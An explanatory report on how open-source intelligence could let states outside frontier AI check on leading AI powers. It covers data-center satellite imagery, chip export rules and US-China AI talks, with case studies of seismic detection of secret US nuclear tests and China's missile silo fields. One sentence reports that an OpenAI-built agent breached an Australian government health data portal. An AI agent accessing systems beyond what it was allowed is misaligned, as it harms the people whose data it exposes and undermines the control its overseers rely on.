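# Open-source intelligence and civil-society monitoring of leading AI powers

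## What independent monitoring is and what excluded states would need from it

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is the analysis of information that anyone can lawfully obtain. Governments use it, and so do journalists, academics and non-governmental organizations (NGOs), who have used it to expose what powerful states kept secret, such as underground nuclear tests and the missile silo fields that researchers spotted in western China in 2021. Researchers now use the same methods to track the growth of artificial intelligence. Epoch AI, a research organization, uses satellite images, among other sources, to keep a public database of large AI data centers. Most states do not build frontier AI, the most capable current systems. They have an interest in this work because it might let them check on the few states that do without taking those states' word.

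Independent monitoring relies mostly on ordinary sources. Satellite images show buildings, roads and power equipment. Seismometers record shaking from explosions as well as earthquakes, and research networks share the recordings. Local authorities publish permits, which may list the generators a company plans to install at a site. Listed companies must file accounts and describe their risks to investors, and these filings can reveal spending on chips or dependence on one large customer. Trade data, including customs and shipping records, shows what crossed a border and at what declared value. Analysts usually combine several of these sources because any one of them may be out of date or wrong. To check how accurate an estimate was, they need ground truth (direct or official information), which often arrives years later or never.

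### Satellite images

Reconnaissance satellites date from 1960, and at first only governments had satellite images, which were highly classified. Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg, writing in the political-science publication Good Authority, describe how that monopoly ended. Civilian programs such as the American Landsat and the French SPOT gave outsiders access to images from the 1970s on, and ABC News used SPOT images to confirm the Chernobyl meltdown in 1986. Private firms began launching their own satellites in the 1990s, but high costs kept images scarce. Cheaper launches then made large fleets of small satellites possible. By 2021 one company, Planet, operated more than 200 and claimed to photograph all of the Earth's land daily.

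Buyers of satellite images care about resolution and revisit rate. Resolution is the length of ground that one side of a pixel covers. A five-meter car is ten pixels long at 50-centimeter resolution and half a pixel long at ten-meter resolution. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* counts anything finer than one meter as high resolution and says an analyst can pick out the main features of a large data center at 50 centimeters. Revisit rate is how often a satellite or fleet photographs the same place. Fleets that cover the globe every day generally do so at a coarser resolution, so analysts use them to notice a change and then buy a sharper image of the site.

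Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation, and older or coarser ones are free. A poor state could therefore afford to watch a handful of known sites, but searching a whole country for unknown ones would cost far more. Access is also not guaranteed, because some governments can legally order their commercial satellite operators to withhold images, a power known as shutter control. In 2026, customers faced restrictions on images of the Middle East.

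### Chips and compute

AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Compute means the capacity that such chips provide, or else the number of operations that went into training a particular model. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is roughly

number of chips × operations per second that each achieves × duration in seconds.

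Running at 40 percent of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. An outsider who has counted the chips in a building can thus estimate an upper limit on the training run it could host, but does not know whether one took place. The same chips can often also be used for inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions.

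Chips of different generations differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert capacity into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match it. Ten thousand chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 20,000 H100e. The conversion is a simplification, because a newer chip may be twice as fast at one kind of arithmetic and four times as fast at another.

Satellite images can't show the chips inside a data center, but much of the electrical and cooling equipment stands outdoors, so outside estimates often start from IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Analysts disagree somewhat about how useful the images are. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to extract from images. The Federation of American Scientists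 accepts that images don't show the chips themselves, but argues that they can be used to verify construction and roughly estimate capacity.

### How near the world is to a two-tier regime

In a two-tier AI regime, some states may develop frontier AI, while others either may not or have no say in the rules. Excluded states are those in the lower tier. The leading AI powers are the states whose companies or agencies build frontier AI. At present, these are mainly the United States and China.

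No treaty creates such a regime. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for the idea, since it recognizes five states as nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The nearest existing arrangements for AI are US controls on chip exports and early talks between the United States and China.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three groups with different access to chips. That was the closest any government has come to writing tiers into law, but nobody ever enforced it. The Commerce Department rescinded it on November 16, 2026, in a new rule with a narrower reach. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department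 considers the risk of diversion unusually high. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*, officials will decide case by case and consider how well each country's own export controls work. Chips going to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting duties.

The rule also covers computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Under the new rule, exporters need a license to ship chips to any data center worldwide that will give companies from China or about twenty other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That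 measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), whereas a large AI data center holds tens of thousands.

The controls only partly resemble a two-tier regime. Brazil and Malaysia did not write them and must live with them, as an excluded state would. But the controls do not forbid either country to develop AI, and their main target, China, is itself a leading AI power. The controls also produce new records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

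The talks are at an earlier stage. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives the Chinese account. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that he also expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip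 row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

The planned AI incident channel between the United States and China is for incidents that can also affect other countries. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that an agent built by the American company OpenAI breached an Australian government health data portal. Under the plan as announced, Washington might tell Beijing about such an event, but that would not ensure that anyone told Australia. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, but the dialogue includes only China and the United States.

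### Accountability

To hold a leading AI power to account, an excluded state needs information about what that power does, a standard to judge it by, and a consequence when it falls short. These requirements follow from Grant and Keohane (2005), *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, which defines accountability as a relation in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Under this definition, which is stricter than everyday usage, a state that simply coerces another is not holding it accountable, because both sides must broadly accept the standard and the judge's right to apply it.

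Excluded states would find it hard to establish that right to hold the leading powers to account. Grant and Keohane distinguish two grounds for it. People may call the powerful to account because they delegated power to them, or because the use of that power affects them. Excluded states have delegated no power to OpenAI or Beijing, so they would have to rely on the second ground, which has no clear limit. Grant and Keohane remark that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys gasoline could take part in OPEC's deliberations. A treaty would strengthen these states' position because they could point to promises the leading powers had made in exchange for the excluded states' consent.

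Grant and Keohane think information may be the easiest of the three requirements to meet and call sanctions the weak point. They conclude that "those who would hold power-wielders to account need power themselves." Great powers do not depend on outside funding and often resist international courts. The only external pressures they consistently face are the opinion of their peers and damage to their reputation. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that its attack on Iraq was legitimate, but it went ahead and faced few consequences.

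Their more hopeful example is trade. Poor countries attacked the farm subsidies of rich ones at the World Trade Organization, and the rich countries, which had spent years criticizing one another's protectionism, found the subsidies hard to defend. The poor countries could also refuse to sign new trade agreements, and the organization began moving haltingly toward limits on subsidies. Publicly available facts about subsidies mattered because there was already an accepted standard and the poor countries had leverage.

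AI has few standards of that kind so far. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That is a standard of sorts, but it is hard to think of a satellite image, permit or customs record that would show a breach of it. A limit on the size of data centers would be far easier for outsiders to monitor.

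### Why the word of insiders is not enough

A regime insider is a government, company or official body inside the regime whose disclosures outsiders would otherwise have to trust. Insiders decide what to disclose and when, so they can mislead without lying. For example, after private analysts published their findings on China's missile silos, US Strategic Command all but confirmed them. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg think it had probably known about the silos long before. They suggest Washington may have kept quiet to protect its sources, or to avoid domestic pressure for a confrontation with Beijing. These reasons are understandable but unrelated to what third countries might want to know.

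Excluded states may not be able to rely on two rivals to expose each other. Grant and Keohane warn that cooperation within informal networks of officials, where the public is absent and transparency is typically lacking, "could easily become collusion against the interests of outsiders." The US–China channel may even require secrecy. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Companies are insiders too, and the Federation of American Scientists found inconsistencies between commercial announcements and images of data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee.

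Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, treat this imbalance of knowledge as a fundamental problem for international institutions. They argue that outsiders whose interests do not coincide too closely with an institution's must check the information it publishes, piece it together and put it into a form others can use, since publication alone is not enough. An institution that persistently withholds what these outsiders need creates a presumption that it is illegitimate, much as a used-car dealer who turns away a buyer's mechanic gives the buyer reason to think the car is defective. Outside checking can also change behavior in advance, because many groups hold fragments of information and insiders cannot predict when someone will combine them into something damaging.

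It is uncertain how well this carries over to AI. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies such as the World Bank, which have published procedures and a reputation for fairness to protect. Two governments that talk in private have less of either. Information also helps an excluded state only if it is affordable and intelligible, and if it reaches officials who are able and willing to act on it. Buchanan and Keohane leave the monitoring mainly to civil society and the sanctions to national legislatures, but the legislature of a small excluded state has little leverage over a leading AI power.

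### Four questions for each case

The record of outside monitoring is long enough to test some of these hopes. Its cases can be compared by asking what the power-holder hid, who found it and how, how accurate the finding was, and what followed. Most states could use a method that relies on public recordings and a university department, but one that starts from an intelligence service's tip leaves them dependent on an insider. Accuracy matters because NGOs have little besides their credibility. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink an oil installation, the Brent Spar, claiming that it held 5,000 tons of oil, and later had to admit that it had greatly overestimated the amount. A state that relied on a wrong figure in a diplomatic complaint would share the embarrassment. Even a correct, public finding may bring the power-holder no penalty, in which case outsiders have gained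 information but, in Grant and Keohane's sense, no accountability.

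## Secret American nuclear tests found by seismologists

Since late 1962 every American nuclear test has taken place underground, nearly all at the Nevada Test Site. The government announced most of these tests and kept the rest secret. When US Energy Secretary O'Leary disclosed the secret tests in her speech *Openness* (1993), she said the government had hidden them to keep the Russians from knowing about them and monitoring them. Norris suspected that the government also wanted the testing program to look less active than it was, according to the magazine introduction to Norris, Cochran and Arkin's *Behind the disclosure of U.S. secret tests* (1988). Norris and Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that opposed nuclear testing and compiled public estimates of warhead stocks. With a seismologist at the California Institute of Technology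 (Caltech), they found more than half of the secret tests years before the government admitted to them.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Seismometers record underground explosions along with earthquakes, so an analyst has to separate the two, starting with location. Seismic waves reach different stations at different times, and the differences show where and when the event began and, less precisely, how deep it was. Earthquakes usually start kilometers down, whereas the holes for American tests were normally no more than about 2,000 feet (600 meters) deep. Earthquakes were also rare at the Nevada site. *Unannounced U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests, 1980-1984* (Cochran, Norris and colleagues, 1986) counts 23 natural-looking events there between 1935 and 1961, all below magnitude 4.5.

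Timing also helped seismologists tell tests from earthquakes. Riley Geary, the Caltech seismologist, noted that most tests took place between 6 a.m. and 4 p.m. and that crews tended to fire exactly on the minute, often on the hour or half-hour. On August 27, 1983, for example, seismometers picked up an event at the test site a tenth of a second before 7 a.m. local time. It was one of eight unannounced events from 1980 to 1984 that Cochran and colleagues identified as tests, and all eight fell within 0.8 seconds of a full minute. They left out a ninth event, which happened after dark and 15 seconds past the minute, as a probable earthquake.

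The shape of the recording gives more direct evidence. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, producing strong compression waves, called P waves, which arrive first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, which produces more sideways, or shear, motion and usually stronger surface waves for a P wave of the same size. An explosion also melts and vaporizes rock, leaving a cavity. Minutes, hours or even days later, the rock above collapses into it, which can produce a second, distinctive signal.

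Location and timing are only circumstantial evidence. They worked well in Nevada because the crews kept to a routine. A government cheating on a test ban could fire at an arbitrary second in the middle of the night, and an analyst who relied on timing might dismiss the event, as NRDC dismissed its ninth event. The waveform is harder to disguise, but a very small explosion may not produce enough signal above the background noise to analyze.

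### The count of 117 and the disclosure of 204

Many of the first secret tests that NRDC found were listed in a monthly journal of the US Geological Survey, itself a federal agency. The journal included an event only if several stations had reported it, so it left out the smallest tremors. Geary therefore went through Caltech's data, which included recordings from Owens Valley and the Mojave Desert, about 200 kilometers from the test site. He found 71 more tests from 1963 to 1978.

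In January 1988 NRDC published a new total of at least 117 secret tests in 25 years, about a fifth of all American tests in that period, according to The Press' *Explosions concealed* (1988), a Reuters report based on the *New York Times*. Most had yields below one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of conventional explosive. The government maintained it had a right to conceal tests, and a spokesman would neither confirm nor deny the count.

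On December 7, 1993, O'Leary disclosed that 204 of the 925 tests in Nevada had been secret. *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) reports that outsiders had already detected 111 of the 204, or 54 percent, through seismic monitoring and other means. The 1988 list had 117 events, six more than that, so a few of them may have been false alarms. Even if all six were, about 95 percent of the list was right. The outside count was therefore a fairly reliable minimum but a poor estimate of the total.

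The shortfall arose mainly because many tests were too small to stand out from background noise. Cochran and colleagues had already noticed this problem in 1986 and estimated how many tests were missing from the official list. The government had announced 82 tests for 1980 to 1984. Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist, had published a distribution of yields showing that 38 percent of all tests had yields of at least 20 kilotons. Foreign stations would easily detect tests of that size, so the government had presumably announced all 36 to 38 of them. If those were 38 percent of the total, there had been about 95 to 100 tests. Allowing for rounding, 12 to 19 had not been announced.

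The Geological Survey's reports showed only eight of these tests, and the Hagfors observatory in Sweden detected five. Assuming that the undetected tests were the smallest, Cochran and colleagues put the detection threshold at one to two kilotons for the Survey's reports and two to three for Hagfors. Caltech's nearby instruments could pick up smaller events, but experiments in basic weapons physics, which the government normally did not announce, sometimes had yields of 100 tons or less.

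People drew opposite lessons from these figures. When the 1988 count came out, Cochran said it was hard to hide a militarily significant testing program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismic Study Finds Secret Nuclear Tests*. After the 1993 disclosure, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reveals 204 Nuclear Tests, Plutonium Exposure* (1993) reported that arms control experts saw the undetected tests as a reason to doubt whether anyone could verify a complete ban. Both views can be right, since outsiders could see that a large program was under way but missed 93 explosions, and the military value of very small tests is open to argument. The public also had concerns beyond the size of the tests, since 34 of the 204 had released radiation into the atmosphere.

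The count had little visible effect on American policy. No treaty required the United States to announce its tests, and it kept conducting secret ones until 1990. O'Leary attributed the eventual disclosure to the end of the Cold War and the need to rebuild public trust in her department.

### Signals that crossed borders

The United States could classify its own seismic data, but other countries could still record the waves from its tests. Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, could run its Hagfors seismic station without American permission. *Nuclear explosions* (1987), a chapter in a yearbook on armaments, gives two more examples of unannounced tests being reported from abroad. In December 1986 the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* reported that the United States had conducted 24 tests during a Soviet pause in testing, including four that Washington had not announced. France's policy was not to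 announce its tests, but seismologists in New Zealand usually reported them.

A foreign station's ability to detect a test depends on its distance from the test, local noise, the rock in between and the equipment. The NORESS array, a cluster of seismometers that Norway and the United States set up in 1984, was far more sensitive to Soviet tests than Hagfors was to American ones. Ringdal (1989) estimated that it could detect explosions of 0.1 kilotons at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, thousands of kilometers away. This estimate assumes normal noise and a "fully coupled" explosion, one packed tightly into the surrounding rock. A tester might muffle the signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity.

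The American case was also unusually favorable to outsiders. Geary found the 71 tests using data from a university in the same country as the test site. Foreign researchers relying on distant stations would have found fewer, and a more closed government might not have let a university keep such records.

### From magnitude to yield

To estimate the yield of an explosion, seismologists measure its body-wave magnitude, which they calculate from the size of the P wave at distant stations after correcting for distance. They then use the relation

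m = a + b log Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the increase in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold. Seismologists obtain both from explosions whose yields they already know, and both vary from one test site to another.

For Semipalatinsk, commonly used values are a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. For well-contained explosions below the water table in Nevada, they are a = 3.92 and b = 0.81. Suppose the Soviet Union fires a device of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. Its magnitude should be

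m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log 150 = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 ≈ 6.08.

An analyst who applies the Nevada constants to that magnitude gets

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.67, so Y ≈ 465 kilotons.

The estimate is three times too high. With the Nevada constants, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would seem to exceed 150 kilotons. The two sites differ by about 0.4 magnitude units at 150 kilotons, and an analyst who subtracts only half of that still gets about 260 kilotons for a 150-kiloton test.

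The difference comes from the upper mantle, the layer just beneath the crust. Cochran (1987) explains in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the mantle below Nevada weakens P waves more than the mantle below the Kazakh site. An explosion of a given yield therefore produces a larger signal at a distant station if it takes place in Kazakhstan.

Even with the right constants, single yield estimates are imprecise. At Semipalatinsk, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36 percent. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a yield limit in 1974, the usual uncertainty was a factor of two, so a measured yield of 150 kilotons meant a 95 percent chance that the true yield was between 75 and 300 kilotons.

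### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

That agreement was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. President Nixon signed it in July 1974, and the limit took effect in 1976, although the Senate had not ratified the treaty. Analysts in the US intelligence community soon argued that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit. The Reagan administration later said that a number of Soviet tests constituted a "likely violation."

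*Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that the accusation of Soviet cheating rested on a failure to account for the geology of the two sites. Researchers had demonstrated the difference in the early 1970s, in studies done within the Defense Department and cleared for publication. The government did not accept that a correction was necessary until 1977, and the one it then chose was too small. Outside scientists, prominent among them the Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes, kept working on the published result, which the government had played down, and tested it with other kinds of waves and newer data. By 1987, Cochran considered the evidence of cheating to have "evaporated."

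### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear tests in July 1985 and said verification would be no obstacle to a ban. On May 22, 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, NRDC proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly run seismic stations near the main test site in each country. NRDC wanted to show that monitoring inside a country was practical and to collect data for designing a future network. Evgeny Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, obtained his government's approval within six days. He signed the agreement for the Academy, and Adrian DeWind, NRDC's chairman, signed for the Americans.

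NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes how a team from three American universities set up the first station on July 9. By the end of August there were three stations, each about 200 kilometers from the test site. The stations began with portable equipment on the surface. Soviet crews then drilled 70 to 100 meters into granite, where there is less noise, to make boreholes for more sensitive instruments.

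The stations recorded earthquakes, industrial blasts, background noise and American tests in Nevada, but not Soviet nuclear tests. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it insisted on switching the stations off around each explosion. A military official flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments and was supposed to return the day after. Delays in getting staff back to the sites kept the stations out of action about half the time that spring. Cochran argued that this need not ruin the project, because its purpose was to learn how to detect secret tests and the Soviet Union was now telling NRDC about its explosions in advance.

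The recordings of American tests were useful for the yield dispute. P waves weaken by the same amount from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction. The US government knew the yields of its own tests, so it could use their signals at the Kazakh stations to calculate the weakening along the route and correct its yield estimates for Soviet tests. Cochran said a preliminary analysis of the data was consistent with Soviet compliance.

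The US government granted an export license for the equipment in little more than a week, but it obstructed the Soviet scientists who came to set up the matching stations in the United States. It would let them visit the proposed sites only if they first went to the Nevada Test Site to watch a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the administration's preferred way of measuring yield. CORRTEX measures the speed of the shock wave with equipment placed close to the explosion. The Soviet authorities objected that its results would be unreliable if the tester gave false information about the rock or the placement of the equipment, and they refused to let the scientists take part in the demonstration. The scientists therefore received only seven-day visas and helped choose the sites from California, using slides, rock samples and maps. In February 1987 a team from the University of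 Nevada installed temporary instruments without the Soviet scientists.

Cochran, who was not a neutral witness, accused the administration of being afraid of scientific truth. He later found some support from Frank Gaffney, who had been a senior Pentagon official under Reagan. *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran, 1990) quotes Gaffney as writing in 1988 that time "wasted" on discussing and testing yield measurements would make it easier to stave off a complete ban.

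### How the dispute ended

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a study published by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress in May 1988, concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. That September, the US and Soviet governments jointly measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from the test's seismic signals. Soviet scientists also published details of 96 old tests in 1989, including exact yields for 22, which gave outsiders more known yields to check their estimates against. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990. However, van der Vink and Paine note that the Bush administration wanted to implement the treaty for a period of no fixed length before considering tighter limits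 on testing.

The private project also continued after the dispute, with a second agreement in 1987 to move the three stations and add two more. In 1988 the US government began paying for the American side. The treaty's verification rules later listed two of the new locations, Obninsk and Arti, among the stations that the United States could use to measure Soviet tests. Instruments inside the Soviet Union could also record Lg waves, which travel through the crust and are too weak to be much use beyond a few thousand kilometers. Combining these waves with other signals reduced the uncertainty in yield estimates to around 15 percent, according to Cochran.

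The two governments had also given each other the yields of five past tests for the 1988 experiment. Independent seismologists could have used these to check their methods. Cochran told the Senate that the Soviet Union had no objection to publishing them, but in July 1990 the US government still kept them classified.

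## China's missile silo fields found in commercial satellite images

In the summer of 2021, researchers publicized three fields of missile silos that China was building in its northern deserts and had not announced. The fields have room for 320 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach the United States from China. Until then, China had about 20 ICBM silos and about 100 mobile launchers. Unlike a nuclear test, which seismometers can detect from a distance, a silo can be found only by looking at the right piece of ground.

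### The training area that served as a template

The discovery began when Hans Kristensen, who directs nuclear research at the Federation of American Scientists, saw a Chinese state television program that showed a column of missile launchers driving along highways and desert roads. The federation's *Chinese DF-26 Missile Launchers Deploy To New Missile Training Area* describes how he compared scenes from the program with satellite images and traced the launchers to a highway near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. The launchers were visiting a training area of about 1,000 square kilometers that outside researchers had not identified before, where China was building new types of silo.

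Images of Jilantai from 2019 show how crews built silos there. They dug a deep hole six meters wide inside a shallower one about 15 meters wide, put up a solid building over it, and removed the building once they had finished the silo. In early 2021 the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* reported that the newest silos were instead covered by what seemed to be a climate tent or inflated bubble. These were air-filled domes like the ones that cover tennis courts in winter. They kept out sandstorms and the cold, which can freeze and crack fresh concrete, and hid construction details from satellites, but they also gave analysts a large, unusual shape to search for.

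### Yumen

Decker Eveleth, then a college senior and a former fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, had already mapped China's missile brigades with Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the center's East Asia program. They had some reason to expect more silos. The Pentagon had written in three successive annual reports that China appeared to be considering silos for its DF-41 missile, and Webb (2021), in *What Are ‘Bouncy Castles of Death’ Doing in a Remote Chinese Desert?*, says the team was looking into rumors and a report that China was adding more than 100 ICBMs. Official hints thus contributed to the search but did not include a location.

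Eveleth searched images of the desert from the satellite company Planet for more domes like those at Jilantai. He found about 120 construction sites near the city of Yumen, in Gansu province. Warrick (2021) first reported the find in the *Washington Post* on June 30, counting 119 sites. In a news story for the center's parent institute, Cipriani quotes Lewis as saying there were "many more than either of us expected."

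A dome-shaped shelter alone is weak evidence of a missile silo, so the identification relied on several signs. Lewis and Eveleth report in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that each shelter stood about three kilometers from its nearest neighbor. Some images showed a circular pit before the shelter went up. Crews were also building what may be launch control centers. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, connected each of these to ten silos.

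Planet's small Dove satellites photographed the area almost daily at a resolution of about three meters. At that resolution, the standard dome, which covers about 4,100 square meters, fills some 460 pixels, but a six-meter hole is only two pixels wide. The Dove images could therefore reveal domes but show little of a silo. Sharper images could show silos in more detail, but each covered only about 30 square miles (78 square kilometers). Lewis and Eveleth estimated the field's area at 700 square miles, so they would have needed at least 23 sharp images to cover it once, even if they had known where it was. They say they could not have found the field without Planet's wide, frequent coverage.

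Lewis and Eveleth first said that construction had begun after February 2021. They then checked older images in the archive of daily images and found that it had begun in March 2020, although most of the work came after February 2021.

That early work shows a weakness in searching by template. China built the first 11 shelters at Yumen as solid buildings between March and October 2020, and the field became public only after China had filled it with domes. A government that used ordinary-looking sheds or scattered its sites irregularly might hide such a project for longer.

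### Hami and Ordos

Eveleth's success prompted others to search. Matt Korda, Kristensen's colleague at the Federation of American Scientists, found a second field near Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, 380 kilometers northwest of Yumen. The *New York Times* published the finding on July 26. The Federation's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reported that construction had begun less than five months earlier, and that there were domes over at least 14 silos and cleared ground for another 19. The outline of the grid suggested that the field would eventually have about 110 silos. Lewis and his co-hosts pointed out on the podcast Arms Control Wonk (2021) that most of that number was a forecast.

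On August 12 the China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force's university, publicized a third field near Ordos in Inner Mongolia, which the Pentagon calls Yulin. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reports that satellite images showed at least 29 silos under construction there, 13 of them under domes. This disclosure came from the US military, but private researchers could then follow the site in commercial images.

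The early counts have held up well. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Ordos. The forecast for Hami was right, and the first count at Ordos, which the institute gave as a minimum, was about a third of the 2026 figure.

Early estimates of the Yumen field's area were less reliable, ranging from about 800 to 1,800 square kilometers, compared with 1,110 in the 2026 estimate. The silo spacing supports the later figure. In a triangular grid with silos three kilometers apart, each silo takes up about 7.8 square kilometers, so 120 silos need roughly 940 square kilometers, plus a margin around the edge.

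### The claim that the sites were wind farms

China neither confirmed nor denied the findings. Its Foreign Ministry told the Associated Press on July 30 that it was not aware of the situation at Hami. Four weeks earlier, the editor-in-chief of the state newspaper Global Times had argued in *WashPost-quoted researcher amateur to say suspected silos are for DF-41* (2021) that the American reports were meant to force China into a statement about its nuclear plans, and that Beijing should ignore them. He called Lewis an amateur because he saw no point in putting the DF-41, a mobile missile, in a silo. Liu and Huang, of the *South China Morning Post*, found Chinese military observers who dismissed the report because they considered silos obsolete and too easy to attack.

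The Iranian state outlet Press TV (2021) mentioned that some people in China thought the sites might be foundations for wind turbines. *The mirage of China's offensive nuclear strategy* (2023), in the Australian online journal Pearls and Irritations, also made the case for wind turbines. It argued that a land-based silo force contradicted Chinese doctrine and that the sites were much closer together than the ten kilometers silos were generally thought to need. It added that a gap of a year or two between laying a foundation and putting up the turbine would not be unusual.

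The argument from doctrine is weak because China has kept ICBMs in silos since the early 1980s. The argument from spacing is not much stronger. Webb notes that with silos three kilometers apart, a direct hit on one would probably leave its neighbors intact. The United States also planned a similar layout in the 1970s.

The removal of the domes covering the sites settled what they were. By late 2021 crews had uncovered more than 40 sites, including at least 29 at Yumen. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* says each uncovered site had an apparent silo hatch on a raised mound, small auxiliary buildings, and an access road with turns wide enough for missile transporters. The finished sites at Jilantai looked the same, and a satellite had photographed what seemed to be crews loading a missile at one of them. The Federation also examined Chinese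 wind farms with a somewhat similar layout, but sharp images showed that their structures were much smaller and plainly different.

The wind-farm claim had a factual basis, because there are turbines near the silos at Yumen. SpaceNews reports that James Lewis, an image analyst at the American defense company L3Harris, examined a year of radar images from the European satellite Sentinel-1. He found turbines and new roads linking them to the silos, and speculated that the turbines were there to power the missile field. Turbines and silos can share land, and some American ICBM silos also stand close to wind turbines.

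### How many silos hold missiles

It is much harder to tell from images whether a silo holds a missile. Crews use a transporter and a crane to load the missile through an open hatch, and the closed silo looks much the same afterward. A satellite that passes once a day may miss the loading.

The main source on loading is therefore the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. The 2024 edition said that China had loaded at least some of the new silos. The 2025 edition, released on December 23, 2025, said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them, nearly a third of the total, with DF-31-class missiles. *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields* (Ali, 2025) reported the figure a day earlier from a draft, and noted that Beijing has described reports of a military buildup as efforts to "smear and defame China."

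Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, could not corroborate the figure from satellite images and thought it might come from human sources or intercepted communications. By July 2026, he and Kristensen had searched images from several companies without finding widespread missile loading at any of the fields, although they stress that it could have happened unseen.

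Many silos appear to be empty. The Pentagon credits China with 550 ICBM launchers, fixed and mobile, but only 400 missiles, so at least 150 launchers have no missile. However, Korda notes that the launcher figure may include some still under construction. Even a missile in a silo may not carry a nuclear warhead, because China is thought to store nearly all its warheads separately.

A state without its own intelligence on China can therefore check the number of silos, but for the number of missiles it must rely on the United States, China's main rival, which publishes its conclusions without the evidence. Kristensen and colleagues warn that such official assessments can reflect worst-case thinking, but they also rely on these assessments to some extent. They can match the Pentagon's figure for China's warheads only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

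The one detailed account of problems in the silo fields also drew on both images and leaks. Early in 2024, Bloomberg reported a US intelligence finding that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. In April and May that year, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for crews to be loading missiles beneath them, and the researchers concluded that China was probably repairing the lids. The images are consistent with repairs, but without the leak, analysts would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the lids.

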